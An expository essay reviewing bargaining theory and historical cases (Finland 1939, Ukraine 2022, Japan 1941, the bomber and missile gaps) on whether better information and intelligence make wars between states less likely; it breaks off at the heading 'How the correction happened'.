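# Historical evidence on whether transparency and intelligence reduce war between states

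## Why would better information prevent a war?

Scholars have long linked war to ignorance. One government misjudges how strong another is, or how much the other cares about the dispute, and the two find out by fighting. *Information, Uncertainty, and War* (Ramsay 2017) reviews the theory that grew out of this idea. In its modern form, uncertainty is one of two major causes of costly conflict, and the other is the trouble states have committing to a deal when no higher authority can enforce it. If uncertainty causes wars, spy satellites, inspectors, free newspapers and well-placed agents should all make them rarer. The theory is quite specific, though, about which kinds of ignorance matter.

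Transparency is a condition in which outsiders can readily observe a state's forces, decisions or politics, whether or not the state wants them to. Intelligence is information a government gathers about others, usually without their consent. Disclosure is a government's deliberate release of information it holds, to the public or to selected states. Each can occur without the others. A democracy with a free press is fairly transparent even when its generals would prefer secrecy, and a foreign intelligence service may know a closed dictatorship very well. A government that discloses something usually has a reason for wanting others to believe it.

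Information about a rival state can concern its capability, resolve or intentions. Capability is what its forces could do if used, resolve is how much loss its government would bear rather than give way, and intentions are what that government plans or wishes to do. An analyst can count bombers in a good photograph but cannot tell from it whether the cabinet would ever send them, which the cabinet itself may not have decided.

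### A deal that both sides prefer to fighting

The standard account comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which starts from a puzzle: war harms both sides, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the fighting ends in. Explaining a war therefore requires explaining what stopped them from agreeing, not just identifying a quarrel or the gains one side hoped for.

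Suppose that states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, that war costs each of them 10, and that the winner takes everything. Both think A has a 60% chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so both would do better under any split that gives A between 50 and 70. The width of that range, 20, is the sum of the two costs. The argument assumes that the sides can divide the prize, or make up the difference with money or other concessions. Fearon thinks they nearly always can in principle (the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska), and that when they cannot, domestic politics is usually the obstacle.

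Disagreement about who would win can rule out a deal. If A believes its chance of winning is 0.75 while B puts A's chance at 0.45, A will take no less than 65 and B will give up no more than 55, so no deal exists. This happens only when the two estimates differ by more than the combined costs of war, here 20 points. The higher those costs, the more the two sides can disagree and still have a deal both would accept.

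The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon shows that they can also begin when the two agree. Suppose, as before, that both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.6, but A does not know whether war would cost B 10 or 35, which are equally likely. If A demands 70, B accepts in either case. If A demands 95, B gives in if its cost is 35, because fighting is then worth only 5 to it. If its cost is 10, B fights, and A is left with 50. Demanding 95 therefore yields A an average of 72.5, which is more than 70, so A knowingly accepts an even chance of war. Even a perfect count of B's tanks would leave A uncertain about B's resolve.

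### Why the two sides do not just tell each other

Facts of this sort are private information, meaning things one side knows about its own strength, resolve or plans that the other does not. The two sides can't simply tell each other these facts and be believed, because each gets better terms by sounding stronger than it is, and each knows this about the other. Suppose B's cost is 35. B keeps 30 of the prize if A believes the cost is 10, but only 5 if A knows the truth, so B will say 10 whatever the truth is, and A will ignore it. The same applies to the disagreement over 0.75 and 0.45. Fearon proves a version of this for announcements that cost nothing to make. As long as A does not choose its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war does not change.

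States also have reasons to hide their strength. The plan of attack that would best convince an enemy that it would lose may stop working once the enemy has read it.

Governments can make their words more believable by backing them with actions that require some sacrifice, such as building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances or stationing soldiers abroad. They can also stake their standing at home on a threat, so that backing down would hurt them politically (an audience cost). Fearon worries that the most convincing signals are often the ones that themselves risk a war, because a bluffing government would not dare to send them.

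That may be too pessimistic. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) argues that soldiers and leaders have found many easy and credible ways to show their military strength. During difficult negotiations with Russia in 1887, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of his secret treaty with Austria, and Russia accepted his terms. The argument seems fair for capability, including support from allies. It is less clear whether it also applies to a government's willingness to fight, because it is hard to think of a document that, like a treaty, could be shown to an ambassador and would prove how many deaths a government is willing to accept.

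Sharing more facts will also do less good than the arithmetic implies if muddle and bias cause most misjudgements. Two governments that are rational in Fearon's strict sense should reach the same estimate from the same facts, so they can disagree about who would win only if some facts are hidden. But he concedes that real staffs may draw different conclusions from the same facts because war is so complicated. He also notes that if hidden facts about strength mattered a great deal, leaders in a crisis should sometimes have concluded that a stubborn opponent was probably stronger than they had thought. Fearon did not know of a single clear instance, although leaders often revise their view of an opponent's resolve.

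### War with nothing hidden

Suppose, though, that both sides have perfect information. They are disputing a prize that yields 100 a year for ten years. A war would cost each side 10 once, and the winner would keep the prize for the remaining years. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year and will be 0.9 from next year on.

If B fights now, it expects 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390. If B keeps the peace, it can receive at most this year's entire yield of 100. From next year, A could fight for the other nine years' yield and expect 0.9 × 900 − 10 = 800, so A will accept no less than 800 of the remaining 900, which leaves B at most 100. B therefore fights, because peace is worth at most 200 to it.

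A split of 60 a year to A and 40 to B would give them 600 and 400 over the decade, so both would do better than the 590 and 390 they get from war. But once A is strong, it would gain by breaking the deal, and B knows it. This is a commitment problem: a deal both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it. B therefore starts a preventive war, one begun to stop a rival from growing stronger. As Fearon points out, B fears the peace it would have to accept next year, and need not fear an attack. A smaller shift could also cause war. With these figures, A can concede just enough this year to prevent war if the rise is to 0.68, but not if it is to 0.7.

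Better intelligence does not help preserve peace in this example, and it arguably causes the war. If B had not noticed that A was growing, it would have taken its 40 this year. It would have given way when it discovered the truth next year, because fighting would by then be worth only 80 to it.

Fearon thinks fear of a rival's growth has mattered a good deal, though usually in combination with other causes. He thinks it made Berlin readier to run risks in 1914, for instance. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, is sceptical that such wars are common. He argues that a war fought over A's rise can end only if one side collapses or a settlement removes the problem, and two fully informed governments could have foreseen that settlement and signed it before fighting. He concludes that wars of pure commitment must be long, ruinous and rare. He also notes that the rising side could compensate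 its rival in advance. In the example, A would have to hand over the whole first year's yield and another 190, which would still leave it better off than fighting, if it had the 190. Fearon allows for something similar in the old European practice of "compensation", by which a state that had gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

A pre-emptive attack, unlike a preventive war, is begun in the belief that the other side is about to strike. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If the prize is again 100, and A wins with probability 0.75 when it strikes first and 0.45 when B does, A needs at least 65 to stay at peace and B will concede at most 55. As in the misjudgement example, no deal satisfies both, but here neither side has misjudged anything. Fearon doubts that a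 first-strike advantage often rules out every deal, since leaders who believe in a great advantage to striking first have generally lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that such an advantage narrows the range of workable deals and leaves less room for other mistakes. Better observation could lower or raise the risk of a pre-emptive attack, because a government that can see preparations is harder to surprise, but one that can locate the enemy's forces has more to gain from surprising them.

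### When watching does not reassure

The security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own defence look threatening to another. It is a popular explanation of arms races but a less complete explanation of war because, as Fearon observes, it does not explain why two frightened states fail to strike a bargain. In the usual versions, states mistrust each other because they cannot observe each other's motives and know that motives can change.

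Two problems limit how well transparency can reassure an adversary that a state does not intend to attack. The first is that defensive preparations may look the same as offensive ones. A neighbour that can tell them apart may relax, but one that cannot will only see more exactly what it has to fear. The second is that even a state that reads its neighbour's current intentions perfectly cannot be sure what the next government will intend.

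Transparency can also be one-sided, with one rival much easier to observe than the other. Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 is close to a pure case. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided Japan attacked at once. Japan had a far better intelligence service and understood Russia's weaknesses in Northeast Asia, while the Russians had little idea how much a decade of reform had improved the Japanese army. Through 1903 Japan offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar's government was sure that Japan would not dare to fight and made no real concessions. Japan could hardly have corrected this error, because the Russians would not have believed boasts about the quality of its troops, and explaining how it meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

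The better-informed side attacked. If the Japanese staff had shared the general European opinion, the two governments would have agreed on who would win, and Japan would have had a much weaker case for war. When only one side learns more, whether that helps depends on whose estimate was wrong. In the earlier example, A's estimate is 0.75 and B's is 0.45. If the truth is 0.6 and only A learns it, A's minimum falls from 65 to 50 and a deal becomes possible. If the truth is 0.75, the error is entirely B's, and giving A more intelligence will not correct it.

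### Does a more accurate estimate always help?

Real intelligence is partial, unlike the complete information considered so far, and its effect is harder to predict. In *Learning to Fight*, Fey (2015) considers a state that begins with no idea of its chances, receives one honest but unreliable signal (such as a spy's report or the result of a skirmish), and then makes a demand of an opponent who knows the true odds. If war costs each side 10 and the prize is worth 100, the risk of war under Fey's formulas is 80 per cent with no signal, 84 per cent after bad news and about 67 per cent after good news. He concludes that learning can make war more likely because the state changes its demand along with its beliefs.

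In the single-signal case, war becomes slightly rarer when averaged over good and bad news. Bad news tends to arrive when the opponent is strong, and it helps because a state that ignored it and kept to its old demand would face war 96 per cent of the time. Good news leads the state to ask for more, which raises the risk from 64 to 67 per cent. For longer runs of signals, Fey finds conditions under which the state will almost certainly end up at greater risk of war than if it had learned nothing.

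Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study how well each side understands its own stakes, which is mostly taken for granted in the bargaining account. In their model, two sides escalate, and each decides how far to go before conceding. At some point that neither can foresee, a disaster leaves both with nothing. A side that concedes in time gets a safe payoff of 1, and its opponent gets 1 plus whatever prevailing is worth to the opponent. Sorokin and Winter ask what happens if both sides come to judge the worth of prevailing more accurately, without becoming more hopeful on average.

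A side that learns how much it would benefit from prevailing in a confrontation will concede sooner if the benefit is small and hold out longer if it is large. Sorokin and Winter prove that the earlier concessions have the larger effect, because only one side has to concede for the confrontation to end. If the benefit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, the chance of a peaceful ending rises from 0.286 when neither side knows its own benefit to 0.533 when both do. If the benefit is between 0 and 1, the chance rises only from 0.800 to 0.873.

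The proof assumes that the two sides start out alike and that their benefits are independent. If they start out alike but only one side learns more, a small improvement in its information still helps, but half as much. If they don't start out alike, a small improvement can do harm. In one example, one side knows its stake exactly and the other knows almost nothing about its own. Peace is almost certain, because the uninformed side gives way nearly at once. Giving that side a little more information about its stake makes disaster more likely.

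Sorokin and Winter say their result is not an argument for opening one's files to a rival, because neither side in the model learns anything about its opponent. They also find that a measure that only makes disaster less likely at each step of escalation leaves the chance of peace unchanged, because both sides respond by escalating further. They include hotlines and better early warning among such measures, to the extent that these do nothing else.

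### How anyone could tell

Theory alone, then, gives no general answer, so the question requires historical evidence. Most statistical work counts militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* lists them from 1816 to 2014. These disputes range from verbal threats to combat, so a finding about them may not apply to wars.

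Researchers usually divide the disputes into dyads, or pairs of states, and observe each pair year by year. Roughly 300 disputes between 1993 and 2001 become more than 500 disputing pairs. For the years before 1993, which include the whole Cold War, the project did not systematically record who acted against whom, so researchers who want pairs must either do new research or assume that every state on one side confronted every state on the other.

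The coding itself is in dispute. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* offers a corrected version that changes more than 72 per cent of the original data and would drop 373 disputes, almost 15 per cent of the total. Some of the errors researchers have found are double counting. According to *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (Gibler and Miller, 2023), the original data record a separate dispute between Germany and Belgium from November 1939 to May 1940 and also place them on opposite sides of the Second World War during the same months.

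Other problems with the dispute data matter more for this question. Many studies use a variable for whether the target of a threat "reciprocated", mainly as a stand-in for audience costs. Gibler and Miller describe a state that falls into an ambush and beats the attackers off with deadly force. Under the coding rules, this does not count as reciprocation, because the other side clearly started the fight. If nobody can establish who started it, the same fight counts as reciprocated. The Correlates of War Project has posted a response to these critics. When it reviewed nearly 150 earlier queries from scholars, it changed 74 disputes and attributed most of the remaining queries to misreadings of the rules.

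Even clean data on wars would leave out the crises that ended peacefully. Gartzke argues that if uncertainty causes war, the same uncertainty must also have been present in those crises, because otherwise the governments involved would have seen which crises were heading for war and settled them. Finding ignorance and miscalculation in the months before a war is therefore weak evidence that they caused it, since a historian might find as much in a quiet year. Gartzke even compares explaining a single war to explaining why a coin came up heads. That seems too strong for cases where the documents show a government changing course because of something it learned, but it is a good reason to compare every war blamed on poor information with a similar case that stayed peaceful.

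Finally, states choose how much information to gather and disclose, so ignorance is not randomly distributed among them. Lindsey (2016) finds that under broad conditions states will often neglect both to disclose information about themselves and to gather it about opponents. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, show why a state may deliberately keep its rivals uncertain about its strength even though this risks a war.

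Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, add that a state may be unsure of its own strength and can pay to find out, through a secret exercise or a weapons test, before it hears an opponent's final offer. Suppose it expects 40 from war, but the true figure could be anything from 15 to 65. An opponent that thinks the state hasn't learned its strength will offer exactly 40, the least the state would accept. That offer also makes learning most valuable. Half the time the state will find that war is worth more than 40 to it, by 12.5 on average, and will fight instead, so learning is worth 6.25. If learning costs more than that, the state doesn't learn and there is no war. If learning costs very little, the state always learns and sometimes fights. War is most likely at costs in between, where the opponent cannot tell whether the state has learned its strength and may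 make a low offer that a state unaware of its own weakness will refuse.

This makes the statistics hard to interpret. Fey describes the empirical findings on battlefield information and the ending of wars as mixed, and Gibilisco and colleagues give a reason to expect mixed findings on how wars begin, too. If private knowledge makes war more likely, but states acquire most of it where war was already unattractive, then private knowledge will coincide with peace in the data.

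## Do governments misjudge the military balance before wars?

If misjudged strength causes wars, governments' expectations before the fighting should show the misjudgement. Those expectations come from net assessment, which compares two sides' forces to estimate how a war between them would go. Assessors first count things such as divisions, tanks, shells and factories, and adjust for distance, terrain and supply. They then have to guess how well each side will fight, how long its people will accept losses, and who else will join in. These guesses can matter more than the count, because having three times as many tanks is no advantage against defenders who use theirs three times as well.

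### Blainey's evidence

Geoffrey Blainey made the best-known case that leaders' estimates of relative power decide between war and peace. When his book *The Causes of War* came out in 1973, Kirkus Reviews reported that he had studied every international war since 1700. He treats a war as a dispute about relative power that ends once the fighting has settled it. In his view, leaders' estimates depend on at least seven things: military strength in the likely theatre, how outside nations would behave, unity or discord at home and in the enemy's country, memories of what war is like, the economy, nationalism and ideology, and the personalities of those deciding. Of everything that shapes these estimates, a foreign observer can hope to count only weapons and factories.

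According to the Hoover Institution's account of the book, Blainey was most struck that leaders typically began wars optimistic. He also found that power between rival European alliances was most unequal just after a decisive war, and that decisive wars tended to lead to longer periods of peace. He used this to argue against the popular idea that an even balance of power keeps the peace.

This evidence can mislead, because losers look mistaken in hindsight. A government with a 40 per cent chance of winning may know its odds exactly and still prefer fighting to the terms on offer. It will lose six times in ten, and a historian who then reads its confident speeches may wrongly conclude that it overrated itself. Such speeches are poor evidence of what leaders believe, because predicting victory also protects a leader's honour and motivates the troops (Debs 2020, *Mutual Optimism and War, and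 the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*). The long peace after a decisive war has another possible explanation, which is that the loser has no army left to fight with. Better evidence comes from what governments planned and stockpiled before they knew the result.

### Finland, 1939

In October 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland to move back the border near Leningrad, hand over some islands and lease it a naval base at Hanko. It offered a larger but emptier stretch of Karelia in return. Finland refused the main demands, and the Red Army attacked on 30 November. Nikolai Voronov, a Soviet artillery commander, wrote in his memoirs that he had estimated the ammunition needed for two or three months of fighting, but that Grigory Kulik, a deputy defence commissar, told him to plan for twelve days. Moscow also set up a Finnish communist government just after the invasion, apparently expecting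 Finnish workers to rally to it.

The Winter War of 1939–40 between the Soviet Union and Finland lasted 105 days, longer than Soviet planners had expected. About 127,000 Soviet soldiers died or went missing, against roughly 26,000 Finns. The planners had been roughly right about equipment. Finland had a few dozen tanks, most of them obsolete, and the Soviets had more than two thousand. But the planners underestimated how hard the Finns would fight and how skilfully they would use the forests. They also overestimated their own army, whose officer corps Stalin had purged in 1937 and 1938. In February 1940 a reorganised Red Army with far more artillery broke through the main Finnish defences. Finland made peace in March and gave up about a tenth of its territory, more than Stalin had asked for in October.

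The Finnish government had made a different mistake. Several ministers thought Moscow was bluffing, while Marshal Mannerheim, who would command the army and knew how poorly armed it was, urged concessions. Better information on both sides might have led to a deal. But Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania let the Soviet Union station troops on their soil that autumn, and it annexed all three the next summer. Finland therefore had good reason to fear that Moscow would use any concession to take more. Even an accurate estimate of the military balance would not have removed this commitment problem.

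After watching the war, other governments lowered their opinion of the Red Army, perhaps too far. The German general staff judged at the end of 1939 that the Russian masses were no match for a modern, well-led army. Germany attacked the Soviet Union in 1941, expecting to defeat it within months.

### Ukraine, 2022

Russian planners made a similar mistake about Ukraine. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) reports that Russia planned to invade over ten days and then occupy the country, so that annexation could follow by August. By early April, Russian troops had withdrawn from around Kyiv, and the war went on for years.

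Like Moscow, many Western experts expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly. The attack did not surprise the experts, since Western governments had published warnings of it, but many misjudged how the fighting would go. Cohen and O’Brien (2024) examine why in *The Russia-Ukraine War*. In an accompanying article, *How Defense Experts Got Ukraine Wrong* (2024), they recall that prominent analysts, many of them political scientists who followed the Russian military, confidently predicted a Ukrainian defeat within weeks. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall in 72 hours.

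Cohen and O'Brien find that the experts grossly overestimated Russian capability and dismissed the chance of effective Ukrainian resistance. They argue that this pessimism limited military aid before the invasion, because sending weapons seemed pointless if the war would end before they could make a difference. They argue that it also slowed deliveries of advanced weapons after the invasion. If they are right, overestimating Russia probably made Ukraine easier to attack.

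The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) partly defends the experts on the grounds that wars are inherently hard to predict. One outcome cannot refute a forecast that gave Russia a 70 per cent chance of quick success. But this defence does not apply to analysts who expressed near certainty, and Cohen and O'Brien criticise their certainty as much as their error.

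The case also shows that the thesis depends on whose estimates are compared. Moscow and most Western experts agreed that Russia would win, but this did not prevent war, because the government that would have had to give way was in Kyiv. In his foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's study, the historian Hew Strachan writes that many people in Kyiv struggled to accept that Russia would invade at all.

### What an observer can count

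Observation can correct errors about equipment fairly well. It eventually corrected the belief that the Soviet Union led in missiles around 1960, and commercial satellites tracked the Russian build-up around Ukraine in 2021 and 2022 in some detail. Skill is harder to judge, because armies rehearse their exercises and seldom show their worst units. Even an army's own commanders may not know how it will perform, as the Soviet case suggests.

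Morale and political will are harder still to judge, though there is some evidence of them. In December 2021 a third of Ukrainians told the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology that they would resist a Russian invasion with arms, and about half said they would resist in some way. An analyst who took those answers seriously would have doubted that the war would be over in ten days. But people may not do what they tell pollsters, and governments have both overestimated and underestimated the will to fight. American officials expected the Afghan government to outlast the US withdrawal in 2021, but it fell before the last troops had left. Seven months later the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Scott Berrier, told senators that he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight and had been wrong.

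### Japan, 1941

Japan's leaders, by contrast, attacked the United States with a fairly accurate picture of the long-run balance. American mills made roughly ten times as much steel as Japan's. In August 1941 the government's Total War Research Institute reported to the cabinet that Japan had lost a simulated war. Admiral Yamamoto, the fleet commander, had told the prime minister a year earlier that he could do well for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would come after.

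Japan's leaders went to war because they expected waiting to be worse. The United States, Britain and the Dutch had cut off most of Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Tojo Hideki, who became prime minister in October, warned a conference on 5 November that the armed forces would have no oil in two years and that Japan might become a third-class nation. Naval planners put their fleet at about 70 per cent of American strength in 1941 and expected that to drop to about 30 per cent by 1944. Japan's decision was close to a preventive war, and more accurate information about American shipbuilding would only have strengthened the argument for it.

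Even so, Japan's decision to go to war rested partly on a misjudgement. Its leaders hoped that Germany would beat Britain and that the American public would then lose the will to continue and accept a negotiated peace. In November 1941 they wrote this hope into an official plan for ending the war. They understood American capability well enough but misread American resolve, which the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor hardened.

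### Shouldn't a refusal have warned them?

A small country that refuses a large neighbour's terms may know something the neighbour does not, so Stalin could have asked why Finland was confident enough to refuse his. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) argues more generally, against Blainey, that rational governments should learn from an opponent's willingness to fight.

They illustrate it with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins 1, the lower loses 1, a tie is worth nothing, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nobody gains or loses. Alice's first thought is to play on a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob will reason the same way, so if he agrees to play, he must have at least a 4. Her 4 can then only tie or lose, so both drop their 4s. Now a 5 can only tie or lose, so they drop their 5s. A 6 can then only tie,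 which isn't worth the fee, so nobody ever plays.

Fey and Ramsay prove that two states will never fight out of mutual optimism if war is costly, if it happens only when both stand firm, and if either can always choose a settlement instead. The result still holds under some kinds of faulty reasoning, such as when leaders take reports at face value.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reject the last of these conditions because it lets a state impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. They reason that if a state satisfied with the status quo could answer every refusal with another round of talks, it would never concede anything, and its rival would be stuck for ever with terms it found worse than war. In real crises, they argue, the rival would attack.

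In Slantchev and Tarar's own model, which allows a final offer, the state making that offer faces the same gamble as in Fearon's example, except that the rival hides its strength rather than its costs. Suppose the prize is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and the rival's chance of winning is either 70 or 30 per cent. A strong rival will accept no less than 60, and a weak one will accept 20. If the state offers 60, it keeps 40 for certain. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when the rival is weak, but when the rival is strong it gets a war worth 20 to it. The low offer is the better gamble as long as the chance of facing a strong rival is below two thirds. Slantchev and Tarar call a state optimistic if it makes the low offer and a rival optimistic if it is strong, so in their model war occurs exactly when both sides are optimistic.

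A refusal reveals that the rival is strong, but by then the war has begun. Fey and Ramsay had objected that nobody is still optimistic at that point. Slantchev and Tarar answer that this objection assumes the rival has only two possible levels of strength. With three, a refusal may rule out only the weakest, and the state could reasonably hold out for favorable terms again.

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay reply that this definition of optimism is misleading because it concerns the offer's chance of success rather than the war's. The numbers support this. A state that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to be strong will still make the low offer, though it gives itself only a 46 per cent chance of winning a war. War is then worth 36 to it and 60 to a strong rival. These values sum to less than 100, so even with their different beliefs there are terms both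 would prefer to war, yet they fight. Fey and Ramsay would not call this mutual optimism. They compare the usual explanation to seeing two students in a lit office and concluding that it takes two people to turn on the light. One optimistic side is enough for a risk of war, and in one of their examples war occurs even though neither side is optimistic.

Much of this dispute is about how to define optimism, because both camps accept that ignorance can lead to war. But the dispute does matter for transparency. Fey and Ramsay find that when both sides are optimistic but still at peace, fully informing one of them can lead to war.

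A real government's refusal is also weaker evidence of its strength than the dice example suggests. Debs argues that a government may be eager to fight because it has good news about its strength or because it cares a great deal about the stakes, and its enemy cannot tell which. When Russia ordered general mobilisation in July 1914, its French allies and its German enemies both celebrated. Russian officials arguably doubted that they would win but were resolved to fight anyway, so Berlin had little reason to read their decision as proof of strength. Stalin could likewise have attributed Finland's refusal to stubbornness.

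### Two kinds of uncertainty in the statistics

Researchers can't look up what thousands of governments believed about each other, so statistical studies mostly infer uncertainty from the distribution of power. *Information, Power, and War* (Reed 2003) tests the bargaining account against records of militarized conflict. It finds that states know least about each other when they are close to equal in strength, and conflict becomes more likely as they approach parity.

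Some arithmetic shows why this could be so. Suppose hidden differences in skill and morale can halve or double a side's effective strength, and that its chance of winning equals its share of the combined strength. If the two sides are equal on paper, that chance could be anywhere from 33 to 67 per cent. If one side is ten times stronger on paper, its chance could only be between 83 and 95 per cent. The war costs used above add up to 20, so only the wider range allows enough disagreement to rule out a deal.

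The finding fits poorly with Finland and Ukraine, where the two sides were far from equal on paper and the errors were enormous. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, traces the link between relative power and conflict to how, when and where states first entered the international system. States enter in geographic clusters and their capabilities change little afterwards, so equal strength may partly be a proxy for being neighbours with a shared history. More than twenty years after Reed's study, *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) still finds no consensus on whether equality or dominance is more likely to set off disputes.

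Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, conclude that uncertainty about how a war would end makes states more cautious, which seems to contradict Reed's conclusion. They measure uncertainty across all the states that might matter to a conflict, giving stronger ones more weight. Uncertainty is highest when several powers are about equally strong, because any of them could join in and change the result. They compare this measure with the onset of militarized interstate disputes, adjusting for alliances, shared borders, rivalry and type of government.

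In the main estimates given in Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?*, the probability of conflict falls from 15.6 to 9.7 per cent when uncertainty rises from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the expected number of new conflicts a year falls from about 11 to less than one. The first drop is more than a third and the second is more than nine tenths, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Within regions, the yearly number falls to about a quarter, but some models show no statistically significant effect on the likelihood of conflict.

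Reed's conclusion is compatible with Bas and Schub's because they mean different things by uncertainty. Reed is concerned with what one side knows and the other does not. Bas and Schub's measure is closer to the uncertainty shared by two gamblers who know that a coin is fair. The gamblers agree on the odds, but neither knows how the toss will land, and each may sensibly refuse a large bet. More information could therefore reduce disagreement between two governments and also remove a doubt that had been holding one of them back.

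Schub's *Are You Certain?* comes closer to measuring beliefs themselves, using declassified documents from Cold War crises involving the United States. It finds that greater certainty about an opponent's military is associated with peace when the evidence justifies that certainty, but not when officials are more certain than they should be. Unjustified certainty is most likely when leaders have no combat experience and when the people who run diplomacy have no part in making the estimates.

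## What followed when the bomber and missile gaps proved false?

In the 1950s American officials twice greatly overestimated the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces, first its bombers and then its missiles. Better intelligence had corrected both errors by September 1961. About a year later, in October 1962, the two governments came close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, so the corrections were not followed by the calm that better information might be expected to bring.

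### The bomber gap

In the spring and summer of 1955, observers reported seeing more than 30 Bisons, a new Soviet heavy bomber. According to *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the observers had seen the same ten aircraft, which flew past an air show, circled out of sight and returned. Early in 1956, the Air Force chief of staff told senators that the Soviets already had more Bisons than the United States had B-52s. The Air Force estimated the Soviet fleet at almost 100.

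That July President Eisenhower let the CIA fly the U-2, a spy plane that cruised too high for Soviet fighters to reach, over the Soviet Union for ten days. The pilots photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and analysts found no Bison bombers at any of them. Because of these pictures, the White House turned down Air Force requests for extra B-52s, the clearest example in this story of better intelligence slowing an arms programme.

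The intelligence did less to change minds about what Moscow wanted. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a 2011 panel discussion, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalled that CIA economists had also studied Soviet factories and found the forecast of 500 bombers impossible. Most officials still assumed that the Soviets wanted the ability to destroy American forces in a surprise attack, so they concluded that Moscow must be building missiles instead, and the forecast became 500 missiles.

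Secrecy also prolonged the dispute. When the CIA issued lower bomber figures in November 1956 without revealing that they came from U-2 flights, some members of Congress suspected the White House of understating them to save money. Soviet radar had tracked the flights, and Moscow had protested within days, so the Soviet government knew more about the U-2 than most of Congress did. Pedlow and Welzenbach report that Eisenhower understood how the flights must look to the Soviets, saying that if they did the same to the United States, "the reaction would be drastic."

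### Counting missiles that nobody had seen

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Americans feared that a few hundred ICBMs could destroy their bombers on the ground and leave too few to retaliate. Kennedy (1958) warned in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958* that the most critical years would be 1960 to 1964.

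*Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, describes how analysts forecast how many missiles the Soviets would have without having identified a single operational launch site. They began with test flights. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August there had been only 15, so the panel concluded that the Soviets were working steadily and not rushing. Analysts then based their low forecast on what one factory could produce and their high forecast on what two could.

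The results went into NIE 11-8-59, a National Intelligence Estimate approved in February 1960. A National Intelligence Estimate gives the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, and an agency that disagrees can add a footnote. The forecasts were for missiles on launchers, and analysts worked out the actual numbers later.

| Date | Actual launchers | Forecast by the intelligence community | Forecast by the Air Force |
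|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The Air Force's forecast for mid-1961 was within the range the other agencies gave, and even the bottom of that range was 35 times too high. One service's desire for money therefore can't explain the whole error. According to Parkinson and Potter, the larger cause was that nobody in Washington knew Moscow had decided to deploy very few of its first ICBM, the SS-6. The Soviets kept testing it, which looked like good evidence that they meant to deploy it. But its fuel had to be kept extremely cold and could not stay in the missile for long, and each site needed an enormous amount of equipment. The SS-7, which the Soviets did deploy in large numbers, used fuel that could be stored.

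Forecasts for later years depended heavily on what each agency thought the Soviets wanted, a question that photographs of launch pads could not have settled. The Air Force's intelligence chief argued that Moscow wanted decisive superiority and would not stop at a force big enough to deter an attack or to strike first in an emergency.

### Who gained from the higher figures?

Threat inflation, a lasting overestimate of an adversary's strength or hostility, can start as an honest mistake and persist because people find it useful. By August 1960, forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 launchers (the Army and Navy) through 400 (the director of the CIA) to 700 (the Air Force). The Air Force would operate most of the missiles and bombers bought in response. The Army had no long-range nuclear force to expand, and the Navy had its own missile submarines to pay for, so both stood to gain from low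 forecasts. The low forecasts were the best available, but Kaplan said that other officials took them less seriously because they assumed that the Army and Navy were also protecting their budgets.

The supposed gaps let Democrats argue that a Republican president had neglected the country's defences. Columnists printed the highest estimates, which Air Force officers had leaked. But some people who repeated the figures were sincere. Gene Poteat, an engineer who worked on American missile guidance before joining the CIA, told the JFK Library panel that people in his industry really believed they were behind.

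The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gained too. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this claim in a paper that June. The historian Timothy Naftali, another of the panellists, said that Khrushchev decided late that year to cut his conventional forces and spend the money on missiles that would take years to develop. His boasting hid the lack of missiles in the meantime. He seems not to have understood that it also encouraged the Americans to build more.

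### How the correction happened

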